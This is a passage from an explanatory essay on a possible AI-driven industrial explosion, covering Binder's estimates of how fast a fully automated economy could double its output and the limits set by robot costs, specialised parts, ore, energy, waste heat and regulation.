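The table below gives Binder's results for the American economy, assuming factories run day and night except for normal maintenance. Each row includes the assumptions in the rows above it.

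| Assumption added | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 134% | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing replace workers | 120% | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 101% | 1 year |
| New equipment takes a month to start work, buildings six months | 80% | 1.2 years |
| People consume nearly half of the net output | 38% | 2.2 years |

At today's operating hours, the last figure would be three years. Data from other rich countries give similar results.

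Binder's estimate is conservative in holding technology fixed at 2017 methods and assuming humanoid robots even where purpose-built machines would be cheaper. It is generous in assuming that machines can do every task in these industries, that the economy already has the ideal mix of industries, and that new buildings go up quickly. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. That seems right for physical output, but because the estimate assumes full automation, it does not show whether or when it will arrive. Someone who reposted a podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), likewise complained that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is.

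### A simpler check

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar doubling time by dividing the value of manufacturing's buildings and equipment by its yearly output. In 2022, American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If it made nothing but more buildings and equipment, it could copy itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI would cut this to a year or less.

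This check leaves out the mines, roads and power stations that factories depend on, and it assumes that every factory can make machinery, even one that makes biscuits. The same division for the whole economy gives a longer time. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, American capital is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so copying it would take about 3.5 years. But much of that capital is housing and offices, which robots would not need. Input-output tables are better because they show which industries make capital goods and what those industries use.

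Binder later assumed that companies could change their methods, using only techniques that exist or once existed, and found doubling times of four to eight months. Some of the gain comes from removing offices, human resources departments and other things that factories need only because people work there. Some comes from old techniques. A 1947 steel mill used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap. By Binder's calculation, the maximum growth rate that American production methods allow has more than halved since 1947 because companies have replaced workers with machines.

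### Getting there from today's economy

Most of today's factories do not make machines. Suppose that in the invented economy, 80 of the 100 machines make consumer goods, 15 build machines and 5 make steel. This economy then builds 10 machines a year, just enough to replace those that wear out. Similarly, the real American economy consumes about four-fifths of its output, and most of its investment replaces worn-out capital.

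Now suppose that longer hours let the machine shops and steelworks produce 40% more, while consumers keep what they already have. In the first year, the economy builds 14 machines, four more than it loses. If all the extra machines go to the shops and steelworks, the total number of machines doubles after about six years and again about two years later.

Binder describes the same pattern for the real economy in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), an essay for general readers. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. At first, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the price of physical goods and might lead factories to hire more people. A boom in factory jobs and rising prices could therefore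 be early signs that the workers and most of today's factories will soon be unnecessary.

### How experience shortens the doubling time

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright showed that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. This pattern, called Wright's law, also fits solar panels, batteries and many other products. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, three doublings roughly halve them.

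Falling robot costs would speed up an industrial explosion. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that production would have to double one to five times to halve the cost. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold increase) | Doubling time after that |
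|---|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3 months |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 2 years | 9 hours |

This is hyperbolic growth. Taken literally, the equations reach infinity after about eight years if halving the cost takes five doublings, and after two years if it takes one. Materials and energy would stop costs from falling long before then.

Two of the learning estimates, three doublings for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips, come from the study by Bloom and colleagues behind the 13% threshold, so they measure research effort, not the amount produced. AI could supply a great deal of research effort, but this is a different feedback loop from learning by making things.

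Learning would also be slow in old industries. The world has already made more than 30 times its current annual steel output, so even if output doubled every year, the total ever made would take between four and five years to double. Humanoid robots would improve much faster because fewer than 100,000 existed by 2025. But a factory needs far more steel, concrete and machinery than robots, so cheap robots alone would not shorten factories' doubling time much.

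### Robots and their parts today

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than the year before. At that rate the number would double in about eight years. Nearly all do work that engineers set up in advance, such as welding the same joint on every car. Newer machines that learn from recordings of people can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but these tasks are still far simpler than building a factory.

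Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that worked as well as a person, day and night, would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. But a $100,000 robot that worked at half a person's speed for 2,000 hours a year would do only $30,000 of work a year, so it would take more than three years to pay for itself, even without repairs or supervision. How well and how many hours robots work is therefore a better guide than their price to how close an industrial explosion is.

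Binder thinks robots need more intelligence, not better hands. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and people with two-pronged prosthetic hooks can farm and weld. An AI able to do every remote job, including engineering and animation, should therefore be able to control a robot. This is a good argument that clumsy hardware can do skilled work, but a weaker one that it can do so quickly, cheaply and reliably.

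Growth could still be fast if robots cost much more than Binder's central estimate. If robots and the computing that replaces workers cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row of the first table rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Binder's essay calls this effect insignificant, which understates it, but output would still double much faster than in any economy today.

Specialised parts are a more serious problem. Each of the 398 industries in the tables covers many products, so an industry average can hide a part that only one company makes. Robot motors usually need magnets made of rare-earth metals, and the best heat-resistant ones contain dysprosium, which comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. Producers could get more dysprosium by mining rare earths on a much larger scale and discarding most of what they dug up. They could also use iron-based magnets, which are about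 a tenth as powerful.

Production of advanced chips might take longer to expand than anything else. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that chip production could be the main bottleneck, though probably not one that would prevent a fast explosion. Binder replied that chip factories are a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, and that building more of them can make up for long production times. This answers how fast a finished robot economy could grow, but it is less helpful for the first few years, when new chip factories would still be waiting for ASML's machines.

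As in the earlier weak-link calculations, displaced workers could move to the jobs that robots can't do. If robots could do all but one task in 20, Binder points out, production could grow about 20-fold before workers ran out. This works well for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but badly for specialised ones such as aligning the mirrors in a chip-printing machine.

If chip factories did multiply, the industrial explosion would also speed up AI. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, adding this feedback loop to those in software and chip design would very likely make AI progress accelerate eventually, even if the software loop alone were not enough.

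### Ore, energy and heat

Miners usually take the best ore first. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. When the percentage halves, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock to get the same amount of metal. Binder estimates that an economy five times as large would need about twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper, and that one ten times as large would need about 3.3 times as much. Below about 0.1%, most copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times more energy.

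These costs would do little to slow growth, because mining is a small part of the economy. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much capital, the doubling time would rise by only a few weeks. Aluminium, which is plentiful in ordinary clay, can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat larger.

Oil is a bigger obstacle. The world has already used about half of the oil it can recover, and the rest would not be enough to build an economy five times as large. Natural gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Solar panels with four hours of battery storage would raise Binder's doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years at the costs expected in 2030, or to 1.9 years at 2023 costs. Nuclear power would raise it to 1.4 years.

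Binder's combined estimate allows for this only by doubling the cost of mining and fossil fuels, which has a much smaller effect. If solar panels and batteries powered everything, and construction delays and consumption slowed growth in the same proportion as in the first table, output would double about every 3.4 years. That is growth of about 23% a year, which would still be extraordinary but is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Better production methods could raise the rate again.

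Solar panels also limit how fast an economy can grow, because today's panels take very roughly a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them. An economy that ran on such panels and reinvested all their energy could not double in much less than eight months. Doubling in weeks would require far lighter panels that lasted only a short time.

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. At present this adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre to the Earth's surface, compared with about 3 watts from greenhouse gases. If energy use doubled every year, the two would be equal in a little over six years. Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway, but dark panels on pale desert sand still add some.

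Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 500 times the world's current energy use, could power a hundred trillion humanoid robots. Heat would be a problem long before there were that many, so on Earth the explosion could last perhaps six to ten doublings unless people accepted a much hotter climate. Most of what people now think of as material poverty could disappear within the first four doublings.

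### What would be rebuilt

The fastest-growing economy in Binder's calculation makes far more machinery and metal than today's economy does. The table compares each industry's current share of American output with its share in that economy, at today's prices.

| Industry | Share now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
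| Primary metals (steel, aluminium and others) | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Robots | almost none | 1.4% |
| Data centres | very little | 0.5% |

Construction and machinery account for over a third of output, while robots account for very little. An observer would mostly see earthworks, steelworks, machine shops and power lines.

Factories without workers would not need to be near towns. They could go where energy, ore and permission to build were easiest to get. Solar farms in sunny places would need around 350,000 square kilometres, about the size of Germany, to generate as much electricity as the world uses today. Deserts would therefore be valuable, especially those close to mines or the sea.

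Ports and railways would have to grow with the mines. Port Hedland in Western Australia already ships more than 500 million tonnes a year, mostly iron ore. Companies could build more such ports, or move the steelworks next to the ore and ship finished machines, which weigh less than the ore. The second option would be better if time were short, because each journey delays when a machine can start making others.

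Factory buildings would probably be cheap and temporary. Suppose one building costs $100 million and lasts 40 years, while a flimsier one costs $60 million and lasts five. If investors can earn 5% a year elsewhere, the durable building costs about $6 million a year and the flimsy one about $14 million. If they can earn 80%, the durable one costs about $80 million a year and the flimsy one $51 million. Binder notes that an economy doubling every year would grow about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would be economically insignificant for almost all of its useful life. The same logic would favour lighter solar panels and roads built to last a few years. Replacing things this often would also create a great deal of waste.

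### Who would buy and own it

During the explosion, factories would sell mainly to other factories, which would buy machines because machines earn high returns. Those returns depend on people or governments eventually wanting what the factories can make. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for three or four doublings. Wealthy people might then want larger houses, and governments might want weapons.

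Doubling the output of goods would make people less than twice as rich. Suppose goods are a fifth of what people spend and the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5. Sixteen times as many goods would then raise the value of total consumption by only 23%. Binder accepts that human services would become relatively expensive, and therefore measures physical output instead of GDP. Critics and defenders of explosive growth can both be right, because the critics are predicting GDP and the defenders are predicting the number of machines.

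Owners of the first automated factories would gain most, as owners of capital do whenever machines replace workers. Binder is more concerned about governments. A state that relies on taxpayers and soldiers has to give some weight to what they want. Rulers with large oil revenues can already ignore their people, and a government that owned robot factories could do the same without oil. Much would depend on whether the public had a claim on the factories before they began to multiply.

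### Strict regulation and a state that pushes

Rules on planning, pollution and safety would slow an industrial explosion by making each new factory wait. If an economy could grow at a rate a when new capital works immediately, and capital instead takes L years to start work, its growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

The table uses Binder's rate for an economy that has to build its own robots. It applies the same delay to everything the economy builds.

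| Delay before new capital starts work | Doubling time, all net output reinvested | Doubling time, half reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 6 months | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 2 years | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 years | 2.9 years | 4.1 years |

The published summary of Binder's interview with Forethought describes roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". That claim seems too strong if regulation means long delays, since a five-year wait more than triples the doubling time. Companies could reduce the effect of delays by applying for sites well before they need them, when they have not yet spent much money, but limits on the number of sites would be harder to avoid.

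Suppose one country imposes five-year delays and reinvests half of its output, while another cuts delays to six months and reinvests everything. After ten years, the first country's physical output would be about five times its starting level, and the second's about 350 times. In practice, the second country would run into public opposition and shortages of oil and sites well before its output grew that much. But even the first country would be growing by 18% a year, faster than any large economy has ever grown for a decade.

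Binder thinks rules would delay an industrial explosion but probably couldn't prevent one, because companies could build automated factories almost anywhere and competition would undermine a ban, just as it would undermine a limit on AI. If an economy doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean producing four times as many goods, including weapons. A global ban might still work for as long as the most advanced chips come from very few factories, because a small group of governments could restrict the supply of chips for robots.

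Authoritarian governments may find it easier to push industrial expansion. They can hold down consumption, override local objections and direct bank lending to heavy industry. China already invests about 40% of its GDP, roughly twice the American share. *Regimes and industrialization*, a study using 200 years of data from most countries, proposes three reasons why autocracies tend to favour heavy industry: they depend on different social groups, have different security fears and control different policy tools. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether such a state could lose the race to build advanced AI but still be first to build industry with it.

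Past examples do not show that forced industrialisation always works. The Soviet Union built steelworks quickly but made poor consumer goods, partly because its planners did not know what people wanted. A listener to the Forethought podcast raised a similar problem for AI planners: AI might calculate how to make a chair with the fewest resources, but prices also show how much people want the chair, and AI would have to find that out some other way. The problem is small while an economy mainly builds machines to make more machines, since the planners know what they want, but it becomes serious when the factories have to start making things for people.
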